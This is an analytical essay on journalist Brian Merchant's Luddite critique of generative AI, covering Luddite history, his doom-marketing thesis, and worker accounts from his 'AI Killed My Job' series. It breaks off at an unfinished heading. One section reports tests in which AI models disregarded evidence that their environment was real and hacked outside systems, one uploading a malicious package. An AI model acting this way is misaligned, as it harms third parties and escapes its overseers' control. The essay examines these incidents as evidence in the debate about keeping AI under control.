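# Brian Merchant's "Blood in the Machine" newsletter and his critique of generative AI

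## Merchant's work since 2023 and what he means by "Luddite"

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who writes about AI, labour and the power of technology companies, and who calls himself a Luddite. Since 2023 he has argued that generative AI (software that produces text, images, code or other media on request, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney) harms workers mainly through how companies and managers choose to use it. He draws this argument from the history of the original Luddites, English cloth workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He believes they were neither stupid nor afraid of technology, and that their quarrel with factory owners was much like the one that illustrators, translators and screenwriters now have with the people who hire them.

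Merchant was a gadget enthusiast before he called himself a Luddite. In a Washington Post opinion piece, *I've always loved tech. Now, I'm a Luddite*, Merchant (2023) recalled test-driving the first Tesla Roadster, living on Soylent shakes for a month and writing a book about the iPhone. He dated his change of mind to Labor Day weekend in 2014, when he came across an academic study of the Luddites.

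Merchant became technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times in January 2023. Roush (2023), in *LA Times hires Merchant as tech columnist*, reproduced the hiring memo of 20 January, which gave his start date as the following Monday. One of his columns treated the AI industry's warnings about its own products as advertising. In September 2023 he published *Blood in the Machine*, his history of the Luddites. The paper laid him off in January 2024. He next became journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, according to the trade site Talking Biz News. He studied how those companies expect to make money, and the institute dates his report, *AI Generated Business*, to 21 November 2024.

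Since February 2025 he has worked full time on his newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, which shares its name with the book and had more than 45,000 subscribers by late October 2026. The newsletter includes *AI Killed My Job*, his series of workers' accounts.

### The cloth workers and the wide frame

In a 2024 Current Affairs interview, *Why You Should Be a Luddite*, Merchant described English cloth-making around 1800 as a trade whose members mostly worked at home or in small shops, ran their own machines and controlled their own day. The law regulated the trade closely. Newcomers had to serve a seven-year apprenticeship, and cloth had to meet quality standards that covered even the stitching, as Bateman and Merchant (2026) explained in the podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*. The early factory owners ignored both requirements. Their attitude, in Merchant's paraphrase, was that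 the technology was new and times were changing. He hears the same argument from ride-hailing firms that call themselves software companies and so decline to follow taxi rules.

The wide stocking frame shows his argument best. On an ordinary frame, a framework knitter made a stocking in one piece. On the wide frame, a worker could quickly make two pieces of cloth and stitch them together, but the seam gave way and the stocking fell apart sooner. Since nobody had to knit a whole garment, owners could give the work to less skilled people and pay them less. The wide frame was a modest change to a machine the knitters already knew well. They objected to owners using it to flood the market with bad stockings and push down the price of good work. Gavin Mueller, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, also stresses quality in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against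 the machine … literally*, saying that the Luddites took pride in their work and criticised the poor goods that came off the new machines.

The workers first asked Parliament to enforce existing laws, set a minimum wage and stop employers from paying in goods instead of money. Some proposed a tax on machine-made cloth. Parliament refused and, in Merchant's account, also repealed the old regulations. The workers had few other options, because the Combination Acts banned unions and they had no representative they could vote out.

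Machine-breaking began around Nottingham in 1811, and it was selective. A factory owner would receive a letter stating how many of the "obnoxious machines" he had and setting a deadline for taking them down. It was signed by General Ludd or King Ludd, a name taken from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly smashed his master's frame but probably never existed. Many owners complied and went back to the old rates. If one did not, a party came at night with hammers and broke only the offending machines. An essay in boundary 2, a journal of criticism, likewise describes the targets as workshops where owners had used new machines as an excuse to lower wages.

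The government responded by sending in soldiers. It made machine-breaking a capital crime and executed dozens of people, fourteen of them on one day in January 1813, according to Kyle Chayka's review of the book, The New Yorker's *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I.* The Luddites also attacked people. George Mellor, the young cloth finisher who is the hero of Merchant's book, was hanged for assassinating a factory owner, William Horsfall. Merchant dwells on the repression because people who mock the Luddites like to point out that the technology won. He replies that the state settled the matter by force, so the outcome is weak evidence of which way of organising the work was better.

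*What the Luddites Really Fought Against* (Conniff, 2011) had already made the main point of this history in Smithsonian magazine, that technology was not really the enemy. The causes of the Luddites' poverty are harder to pin down. Chayka reports that a Lancashire weaver's weekly pay fell from twenty-five shillings in 1800 to fourteen in 1811, but those were also years of war with France. Merchant himself cites a crop failure and a trade embargo that cut off the American market, and he calls the embargo one of the big reasons for the uprising. Pay would probably have fallen somewhat even if no owner had bought a new frame. The record is therefore good evidence of what the Luddites objected to, but much weaker evidence of how much of their poverty the machines caused.

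### Luddism as a test for technology

Drawing on this history, Merchant defines a Luddite as someone who opposes particular uses of machinery that harm workers or communities but does not object to technology itself. In NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026), he called the real Luddites "anti-technology being used to exploit people". He often quotes an 1812 Luddite letter that declared war on machinery "hurtful to commonality".

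The definition excludes two common meanings of "Luddite", a person who fears or is baffled by technology and a person who wants to be rid of machines altogether. The Luddites operated machines for a living and modified them, and Merchant compares them to hackers. Nathan J. Robinson, who interviewed him for Current Affairs, offered Ted Kaczynski in his cabin as the archetype of the second meaning. To counter that reading, Robinson recalled a device from Merchant's book that counted the threads in a piece of cloth. Workers wanted it because it would prove that their cloth was good, but employers didn't because they might have had to pay for the quality. Merchant applies the same reasoning to current technology. He can imagine a ride-hailing app owned by its drivers, and a generative AI whose makers asked artists for consent and paid them. He says people might be happy to contribute to such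 an AI.

Merchant does not quite resolve whether a machine can always be separated from its use. When Edmund Cartwright, the inventor of the power loom, sent his machine to some weavers for comment, they refused to touch it because they understood that he meant to automate their work. Automating weaving was the loom's whole purpose, so the use and the machine are hard to separate. Merchant partly concedes this when he says that the politics of a technology are "sort of built into" it from the start. His definition therefore allows a Luddite to refuse a machine outright if its only available use is harmful. Whether that applies to generative AI depends largely on whether it is more like the wide frame or Cartwright's loom.

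The harm he most often has in mind is deskilling, which means reorganising work so that it needs less skill and pays less. An owner breaks a skilled task into simpler ones, or has a machine do a rough version, and then hires someone cheaper to finish it or keeps the same worker at a lower rate. The worker loses the bargaining power that came from being hard to replace. In the Post, Merchant wrote that hosiers and factory owners used automation less to replace workers openly than to deskill them and drive down their wages, and that media bosses, call-centre operators and film studios were now using AI in much the same way. If he is right, a count of lost jobs will miss much of the damage, since deskilled workers are still employed.

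### The new Luddites

By early 2024 Merchant thought the Luddites had successors. *The New Luddites Aren't Backing Down*, his February 2024 essay in The Atlantic, is about activists who were organising against generative AI and other technologies and reclaiming the insult "Luddite" for themselves. *The Neo-Luddite Movement*, a post on kottke.org, lists the people he compared with the original Luddites: writers at technology publications who had gone on strike; the Hollywood writers and actors who struck in 2023; the Authors Guild, which was suing AI companies; and a group of masked activists who disabled self-driving cars.

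The screenwriters are Merchant's clearest example. He told Current Affairs that the studios wanted the option of generating a script with AI and then paying a writer a reduced fee to rewrite it, without the residuals (payments for later showings) that an original script earns. The stocking-knitters faced almost the same kind of deskilling. The writers' union refused to let studios use AI in this way, and Merchant counts the result as a victory. The car activists, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel, found that a traffic cone on the bonnet stops a driverless car until the company sends somebody to remove it. They filmed themselves doing this, and the videos spread, which gave them a chance to explain why they did not want the cars on their streets.

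These groups had little in common by trade, and driverless cars are not generative AI, but Merchant connected them through the test from the 1812 letter. In *The New Luddites Aren't Backing Down*, he wrote that he did not want to halt progress, but that people should judge a technology by whether it benefits a few while hurting many, and resist it if it does. In interviews he also objects that companies impose these systems on people who have had no say in them, and his proposals for worker control start from that objection.

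On 21 September 2025 Merchant published "The Luddite Renaissance is in full swing" in *Blood in the Machine*, writing in the subtitle that the new Luddites were rising that autumn. The crowds were small. *They've Come to 'Free the iPad Babies'*, Brown's New York Times report, put one anti-smartphone march in Manhattan that month at about 100 people. Many of these newer Luddites are students who give up their phones because they worry about social media and mental health. Merchant welcomes them, although their grievance has little to do with wages.

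Merchant's own account of the protests has also shifted. His later column *On Refusing AI* describes a "new mode" of protest. The earlier backlash focused on the faults of particular products and companies. Now people who have seen what AI can do are asking whether they want it in a given part of life at all. This is closer to the weavers who refused to use Cartwright's loom than to the knitters who objected to how an owner used a frame.

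### Is there anything to smash?

Chayka's review raises an obvious problem for the parallel. Luddites could disable a stocking frame in a workshop with a hammer, but there is no single AI machine to break. If somebody attacked the servers that run a program, its owner could run it somewhere else.

This is a weak objection to Merchant's definition, which concerns what people oppose and leaves open how they oppose it. He calls machine-breaking a tactic of last resort, which the Luddites took up when they could neither vote nor legally form a union. Their successors can do both. Some AI also runs in machines that people can physically attack. Rushkoff (2024), in *What Would Luddites Say About Waymo Cars?*, interviewed Merchant after people in San Francisco had set fire to a driverless taxi. Data centres also need building permits, and NPR reported that in June 2026 New York moved closer to a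 law that would pause the construction of new ones. Chayka's point applies there as well, since a company that cannot build in New York can try another state.

The objection is stronger when it comes to leverage. A threatening letter worked in 1811 because the owner had invested in machines within walking distance of the people he was underpaying. The screenwriters had a different kind of leverage because they could all stop work together. A freelance illustrator whose client has switched to an image generator has neither kind of leverage. The story of the Luddites explains what is happening to such workers but offers very little they can do about it.

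Another problem is that buyers may accept the new products. Chayka notes that many people in the Luddites' time hoped customers or the government would reject the shoddy new goods, but everyone got used to them. Jennifer Delton, who reviewed Merchant's book in Salmagundi, expects people to accept AI too, because it makes routine tasks easier. The complaint about quality also weakens as the models improve, which never happened with the complaint about stockings with a seam down them. The complaint about pay and control does not depend on bad output, so Merchant's case would be stronger if it relied on that complaint alone.

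Goedecke (2026) raises a newer objection in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, arguing that programmers who are angry about AI are wrong to identify with the Luddites. Their trade has always consisted of automating other people's work, from typing pools to travel agencies, so they resemble the mechanics who built the power looms. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not apply to translators or illustrators, and Goedecke's own history rather supports Merchant. About fifty years after the Luddite rising, he writes, better manufacturing methods let employers put boys and labourers on the machines in place of the well-paid mechanics, whose skill was no longer needed.

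## His claim that AI companies sell their products through hype and fear

The heads of AI companies warn that their technology might end the world, and Merchant thinks these warnings help them sell it. He first argued this in spring 2023, in a Los Angeles Times column titled "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had been telling interviewers that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us" and that it would be crazy not to be a little afraid.

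Merchant argues that people should read warnings of AI catastrophe as advertising, because the warnings make an AI company's product seem all-powerful and the company gains when people think it is. He thought frightening customers was no obstacle for a company selling "the fearsome power that your service promises", a line that Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. He now calls the practice doom marketing. Weiss-Blatt found the same logic in Joseph Bernstein's earlier writing on Facebook. Bernstein thought that alarm about disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch, because advertisers want a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

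### AGI in place of a business model

*AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) applies the idea to OpenAI's whole history. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or exceed people at any intellectual task. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more commercially, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Max Read, a technology critic interviewed in CJR's *Q&A* (2025), objects that there is no agreed, measurable definition. He adds that the vagueness was worth money to OpenAI, because its contract let it leave its partnership with Microsoft once its own board declared that AGI had arrived.

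Merchant opens with a 2019 interview in which Altman admitted that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no plan to make any. Altman said that once the company had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return. The audience laughed, but Merchant believes Altman meant it. He argues that for years OpenAI attracted investors, researchers and press with the promise of AGI, where another company would have needed a business plan.

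His main evidence is the timing of OpenAI's announcements. The company put AGI at the centre of its charter two months after announcing the departure of Elon Musk, its biggest donor. In February 2019 it showed reporters a text generator that it declined to release, citing the danger, and by Merchant's account this drew more interest than anything since the company's launch. A month later it set up a profit-making arm, and in July it announced a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft to build "beneficial AGI". In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, and the company soon announced a safety committee and a new model on its "path to AGI".

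The pattern is real, but sincere belief could also explain it. OpenAI's leaders say they realised in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars a year in computing power, and people who believed that would also talk about AGI whenever they asked for money. The pattern also doesn't fit every deal, as Merchant himself notes that OpenAI did not explicitly mention AGI when it announced a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023.

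He also warned about the industry's finances. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, projected over a year) was $3.4 billion in June 2024, while David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia estimated that the industry needed $600 billion a year to justify its spending. Merchant called the long-term bet on generative AI as cost-cutting software "deeply dubious", because the software was unreliable and made things up. He could easily imagine companies dropping it once their trial periods ended. Investors were not deterred. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion when he wrote, and in August 2025, in Blood in the Machine's *AI disagreements*, he noted that it was considering a share sale at a $500 billion valuation.

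Customers did not leave either. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly fifteen times the 2024 figure, although it had barely moved in two months, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Costs have kept pace, and in the third quarter OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Merchant underestimated demand, but he had good reason to doubt that the business could pay for itself, and OpenAI has not yet shown that it can. It is now harder to argue that talk of AGI stands in for a product, because companies that pay for the software every month are presumably getting some use out of it.

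### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He had worked there and at OpenAI for three years. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the labs were "gambling with our lives". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported that the thread had 169 million views. Coxon also thought people were underestimating what AI can do, according to an Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

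Coxon's colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building.

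When friends and readers began asking Merchant whether AI was going to kill everyone, he answered in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that it was not. He thinks people should worry about the companies, which are building systems for mass surveillance and automation, have supplied governments with machine-generated kill lists, and have let their models hack other firms. AI systems did these things, he wrote, because "people have programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". He added in the subtitle that the fear of extinction may still help the movement against big tech.

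He knows the believers fairly well, having spent a long weekend at one of their main conferences. He accepts that the belief is older than the AI boom and is shared by executives and ordinary researchers, many of whom put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. But he defines existential risk, or x-risk, a little too narrowly, as the possibility that AI will become "sentient or semi-sentient" and set out to exterminate humanity. The term normally covers any way AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and a machine could do either without being conscious.

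### Self-interest and sincerity

Even if both of Merchant's premises are true, they show only that AI companies have a motive to exaggerate. A burglar-alarm firm also has a motive to exaggerate the risk of burglary, but that risk is still real. Merchant came close to granting this in *AI Generated Business*, where he called it "immaterial" whether people in the industry believed in the risks, since the risks served marketing either way. That is a reasonable claim about what the warnings do for the companies, but it is not a reason to think the warnings are false.

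The theory does not easily explain warnings from people who resign. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), and has no sales to gain from frightening people. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the public warnings are milder than the private ones, whereas a company using fear to sell its products would exaggerate in public. Other prominent doomsayers have no AI product to promote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

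Merchant can reply that a sincere warning still works as an advertisement, whoever gives it. But he also treats reassurance as marketing. When Altman said in January 2024 that AGI would "change the world much less than we think", Merchant suggested that Altman was lowering the expectations of disappointed corporate clients. If alarm and calm both count as marketing, the theory fits almost anything an executive might say, which makes it very hard to test.

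Whether fear sells at all is less certain than the column implied. Merchant gives no figures, and his own history of the industry includes examples for and against. OpenAI profited from withholding its text generator, but Google, which already had a reputation for creepy products, held back a chatbot partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. OpenAI seems to have gained from a more specific message, that the technology was dangerous and that OpenAI was the careful company to buy it from.

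Anthropic used a similar message in April 2026, when it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" in a Guardian interview listed in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. She also complained that the restriction kept independent experts from checking the claims. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Khlaaf may well be right about the motive, but Anthropic's central claim about the model's hacking ability was largely true.

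Bode makes a subtler version of the charge in *Selling You The End Of The World*. He thinks executives use doomsday talk to scare lawmakers into rules that the companies get to write, and he treats Anthropic's remarks about slowing AI development as free publicity before a stock market listing. He points out that Anthropic said only that a slowdown would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and made no commitment. This is better evidence than the timing of press releases because it lets readers compare what a company says with what it does. They can make the same comparison with Amodei's response to Coxon.

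However, sincere agreement within the industry is only weak evidence of the danger, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take jobs at AI companies. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen and that journalists repeated round numbers without asking where they came from. The complaint is fair for a figure like 10%, which is a personal judgement rather than a calculation. Merchant's argument would be stronger if he made this complaint and left out the sales motive.

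### Does AI only do what people direct it to do?

Merchant's argument for dismissing extinction is that people direct AI. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies had to explain incidents that bear directly on this claim. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the set-up connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

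Much of this supports Merchant. People built the models, told them to attack something, gave them false information about where they were and left the connection open. It would be absurd for a company to escape blame by blaming its software. Bode similarly argues that talk of a rogue machine helps shift accountability away from the firm that designed it badly.

But nobody directed the models to break into those particular systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly. "Allowed", the word Merchant uses when he first mentions such hacks, describes this well, unlike "directed". He conflates being responsible for what an AI does with being in control of it. Someone can be responsible without being in control, as a dog's owner is when it bites a postman while he is shouting at it to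 stop.

AI safety researchers worry mostly about control. The four incidents fall far short of extinction, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of them. But they show that a model can cause harm its makers neither intended nor foresaw, without having a mind of its own in any grand sense. Merchant is confident that people can stop harmful AI whenever they choose, so he still needs to explain how they would keep control of much more capable systems.

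### The Riemann hypothesis and the charge of hype

On 13 September, in a post titled *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say* (2026), Merchant recommended a "sharp and to-the-point" takedown of language models' mathematical proofs, which he said explained "what purpose they really serve". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Many people considered the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

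Anthropic surely enjoyed the publicity, but the proof is correct, and outsiders can check it without trusting the company. Even a sceptic about AI prose can accept the mathematics. Sloan (2026), who dislikes the smooth, machine-written prose creeping into AI companies' publications, urged people in *The human voice* to read Alpöge's announcement because a person had so clearly written it.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies are mainly selling an illusion of ability. It has little bearing on claims about extinction, and a model that can prove a theorem may still be bad at ordinary office work. It also does not undermine Merchant's complaint about pay and control, which, as Read told CJR, does not depend on the technology being broken. A more capable machine gives managers a stronger threat to use against workers. By September 2026, Merchant was already calling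 the technology sophisticated and potentially disruptive, especially in cybersecurity.

### Denying the risk and welcoming the fear

Merchant tells readers that AI will not kill them, then observes that the fear of it may be useful. These positions are consistent, because a person can think a belief is false and still predict that it will have good effects. He is hardly deceiving anyone, since he gives his own view first.

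Merchant's claim about doom marketing conflicts with his more recent view. If talk of extinction advertises AI, it should help the companies, but he now expects it to help their opponents. His September post partly answers this by explaining why Coxon's warning spread so much further than earlier ones. In 2023 the public could dismiss AI executives as eccentrics. By 2026 the companies were far richer, people had seen how they behaved, data centres were being built near people's homes, and models going rogue were constantly in the news, so a warning that had once impressed investors could now anger voters. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens his original charge. Once the warnings start to reduce public support for the companies, sincerity becomes a better explanation of why their staff keep making them.

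Writers on the left disagree about how to respond to fear of AI. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes much the same argument about data centres and AI weapons. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, wants people to challenge a story that he says the industry has imposed on them. Jones fears that repeated false alarms leave the public unsure what to believe. By contrast, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, advises readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Merchant agrees with Seymour about the facts and perhaps with Futrelle about the politics.

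He could avoid the difficulty by arguing from the companies' beliefs rather than his own. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* does this, and so does Merchant when he asks the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor why companies that see even a small chance of killing everyone keep building. A company that warns of extinction is either behaving recklessly, if it believes the warning, or misleading the public, if it doesn't, so people have grounds to restrain it without first determining how likely extinction is.

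Their demands would still depend on which danger they had in mind. A movement that feared extinction might settle for a pause on training more powerful models, which would not help an illustrator whose client is already satisfied with the current ones.

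## "AI Killed My Job": what workers report and how far it can be generalised

Merchant's evidence about people like that illustrator comes mostly from the workers themselves. In spring 2025 he published a story on what he calls the AI jobs crisis, meaning the layoffs, pay cuts and worse conditions that managers bring about or justify with AI. So many readers wrote to him about their own jobs that in May he asked on the social network Bluesky, "Did AI kill your job?" and gave an email address for replies. He had received hundreds by the time he spoke that year to Charter, a publication about the workplace.

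Merchant chooses which accounts to publish and devotes one article to each trade. Workers tell their stories largely in their own words, many anonymously. For the first article, on tech workers, he picked fifteen from scores of accounts. Articles followed on translators in August 2025, visual artists on 16 September and copywriters in December. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison counted twelve copywriters in the December article (Willison, 2025, *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*). By May 2026 Merchant had also collected accounts from tutors, lecturers, librarians and exam graders.

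### What the workers describe

Few of the tech workers had been replaced by software. Some had lost their jobs in layoffs at companies with an "AI-first" strategy, including Dropbox and the security firm CrowdStrike, but Merchant told Charter that most of what he heard was about managers using AI in ways that sped up work but lowered its quality. One Google employee had watched colleagues put AI-generated code into important infrastructure. The accounts usually give one side of a workplace dispute, but Google replied to this one, saying that AI now generated about 30% of its code and that its engineers reviewed code rigorously.

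The translators were much worse off. Their rates were collapsing, work was becoming scarce, and some were considering leaving the trade or declaring bankruptcy. The illustrators and graphic designers in the September instalment described the lower wages and degraded work familiar from Merchant's writing, and in some cases outright replacement.

Copywriters had often gone through several of these stages in turn. One told Merchant about going from running a promising business to editing AI drafts "at a steep discount", because clients believed most of the work was already done. Another contributor, Jacques Reulet, ran customer support at a software firm and wrote its user instructions. When he first answered the call in May, he said AI had not quite killed his job, but he now spent most of his time training chatbots to do work he would once have trained people to do. Six months later he told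 Merchant that the company had let him go the week before Thanksgiving, because the bots had become good enough.

In education the accounts vary even more. According to AI Productivity's summary, *Educators Say AI Is Hollowing Out Their Jobs From Both Ends*, an essay-grading operation that used to employ 45 to 60 people during training periods now uses 8 to 12. AI scores most essays and people handle the ones it cannot process. A community college tutor had her hours cut after the college brought in an AI tutor, and eventually quit. An IT worker at Texas A&M resigned rather than take training in Microsoft's Copilot. Of these cases, only the grading jobs were clearly lost to a machine doing the same task.

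### Why creative freelancers go first

Merchant reported on creative workers before he started the series. For *AI Is Already Taking Jobs in the Video Game Industry*, a 2024 article in WIRED, he interviewed artists at large game studios. One of them, whom he called Noah, worked at Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty. The company had approved image generators for concept art, the sketches that show a development team what a character or place might look like. In January 2024 Microsoft, which had bought Activision three months earlier, laid off 1,900 people across its games business. Noah said that many 2D artists were among them and that the remaining concept artists had to use AI.

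It is hard to say how many of those artists would have kept their jobs without image generators. Companies usually cut staff after a merger, and studios across the industry were shrinking after the pandemic boom. Noah's account of how the work changed for the artists who stayed is easier to accept, since they could see the change for themselves.

Concept art is an obvious place for studios to start using AI because players never see most of it. A studio that puts an AI-generated picture on the box risks mockery, whereas a rough sketch only has to give a modeller the general idea. The buyer decides whether the sketch is good enough, and no audience is there to object. The same is true of a technical manual that few people read closely, or the twentieth product description on a shopping site. Activision did sell an AI-generated item in the Call of Duty store, so companies sometimes use AI where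 customers can see it, but keeping it out of view removes one of the main reasons to hesitate.

Freelancers are also easy to drop. A client can just stop commissioning a freelance illustrator, while an employer has to dismiss a staff illustrator and may have to pay severance and fight a union. Generative AI produces text and images most readily, and clients already buy these by the word or the piece, so they can easily compare a machine's price with a person's. Merchant acknowledged to Charter that these vulnerable jobs "might not be immense in number".

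### A translator's pay

Post-editing means correcting a machine's translation, usually for less pay than translating from scratch. It is the clearest modern case of the deskilling that Merchant found among the stocking-knitters. One technical translator in the August instalment reported that post-editing paid a quarter of his translation rate and took him just as long. He had once earned six figures in good years, but in 2025 he had earned about €8,000 by the time he wrote.

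Suppose a manual takes him eight hours and used to pay €400, or €50 an hour. As a post-editing job it pays €100. If he still needs eight hours, he earns €12.50 an hour, 75% less. The agency bases its discount on the idea that the machine has already done most of the work. If that were true and he finished in two hours, he would still earn €50 an hour and have the rest of the day for other jobs.

So the dispute is about how long post-editing takes. A translator checking a technical text has to read the original, read the machine's version and work out whether each fluent sentence is also correct, which can take as long as translating it from scratch. On routine text with a good system, post-editing may well be much faster, and the discount is then easier to defend. The agency sets the rate before the translator has seen how bad the draft is, so he is in a poor position to argue either way.

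Lower rates explain only part of the man's losses, so he must also have lost a good deal of work. A three-quarters cut in his rates would reduce €100,000 a year to €25,000. Merchant published the account in August, so the €8,000 covers perhaps half a year, and at that pace he would earn around €16,000 in 2025.

Generative AI is also only partly to blame for translators' difficulties. Agencies were offering post-editing work well before ChatGPT. In the 2025 study *Lost in Translation*, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions by their use of Google Translate. Translator employment grew more slowly where use rose faster, and they estimated that this led to about 28,000 fewer translation jobs nationwide between 2010 and 2023. Most of that period came before the current boom, so the translators who wrote to Merchant may be describing the late stage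 of a long decline that newer models have accelerated.

### What "killed" means

Reulet and the essay graders fit the series title in its ordinary sense, because software took over tasks that people had been doing. The translator still had work, but on terms that made it nearly worthless, and the Google employee still had a job but disliked what it had become. Merchant groups these cases together because he thinks managers are using the same technology for the same purpose. That is reasonable in a collection of testimony, but it means the series is not a count of layoffs.

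Dropbox, which cut about a fifth of its staff in October 2024, is a harder case. Its chief executive, Drew Houston, attributed the cut to weakening demand for file storage, and the company was counting on Dash, an AI search tool. A worker laid off in a cut like that may not have been replaced by a machine. The company needed money for an AI product and took it from the budget that paid the worker's salary. From the worker's perspective, AI was plainly involved. But a mature business with falling demand would probably have cut staff anyway, and might have spent the savings on something else.

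CrowdStrike laid off 5% of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive connected the cuts with AI, writing that it flattened the company's hiring curve. A laid-off employee usually can't tell whether AI had really made the team more productive or the company was using it as a respectable excuse for saving money, a practice known as AI washing.

Freelancers may know even less about why they lost work. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), a report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, mentions a 62-year-old writer in New Jersey who had lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI had played a role. She may be right, but clients rarely explain why they stop commissioning letters, and budgets also shrink for ordinary reasons.

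This uncertainty affects some accounts much more than others. A translator knows his old rate, his new rate and how long the work takes, while a laid-off programmer is guessing at why managers cut his job. Merchant's sources are therefore most reliable on harm to pay and working conditions, which is also the harm he cares about most.

### How representative are the accounts?

Anyone who answers a call headed "Did AI kill your job?" already believes that it did, or at least might. People whose work AI has made easier have little reason to write in. Merchant then chooses which accounts to print, and he told Charter that he had expected to find managers using AI to get more work out of people. Hundreds of replies chosen in this way can show that something happens and how it happens, but not how often.

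The selection does not all favour his argument, though. A call for jobs that AI had killed ought to attract stories of outright replacement, but he said that worse working conditions were more common. The method also misses some of the people most affected. A graduate who wasn't hired because a chatbot was doing the junior work has no lost job to report, and may never learn that there was a vacancy.

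A national survey partly avoids the problem of who chooses to write in. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 employed Americans whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said they had and 95% said they had not (Dixon 2026, *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*). Around 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% had received a promotion or advancement that they connected with AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised by how few had lost a job to AI.

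Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. Three percent of the roughly 160 million employed Americans is still nearly five million people. People fear much higher losses. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing a job to generative AI within two years.

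As Dixon points out, the survey covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone whom AI had put out of work and who was still looking. A rough calculation suggests that this omission makes little difference. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025), a survey of 139 people who had lost a job in the past year, 4% said AI had replaced their role and another 9% said it had reduced the need for their role. If 13% of the unemployed in 2026 had also lost their jobs to AI, including them would raise Dixon's figure to about 3.4% of the workforce.

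A more pessimistic assumption changes the result only a little. In an Ipsos survey reported in NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), 41% of unemployed respondents said AI had already harmed their field. Harm to a field is a much looser test than losing a job, but even if all of them had lost a job to AI, the total would be below 5%. The total excludes people who have stopped looking for work, and nobody knows how many of them blame AI.

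The survey's larger weakness, for judging Merchant, is that it covers the whole economy. The United States has fewer than 100,000 translators and interpreters, so a representative sample of 1,250 workers would contain less than one on average. Every translator in the country could lose most of their income without changing Dixon's result. His survey is good evidence that AI has not already destroyed jobs on a huge scale, but Merchant doesn't claim that it has. The survey provides almost no evidence about the trades in the series.

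### Payrolls and young workers

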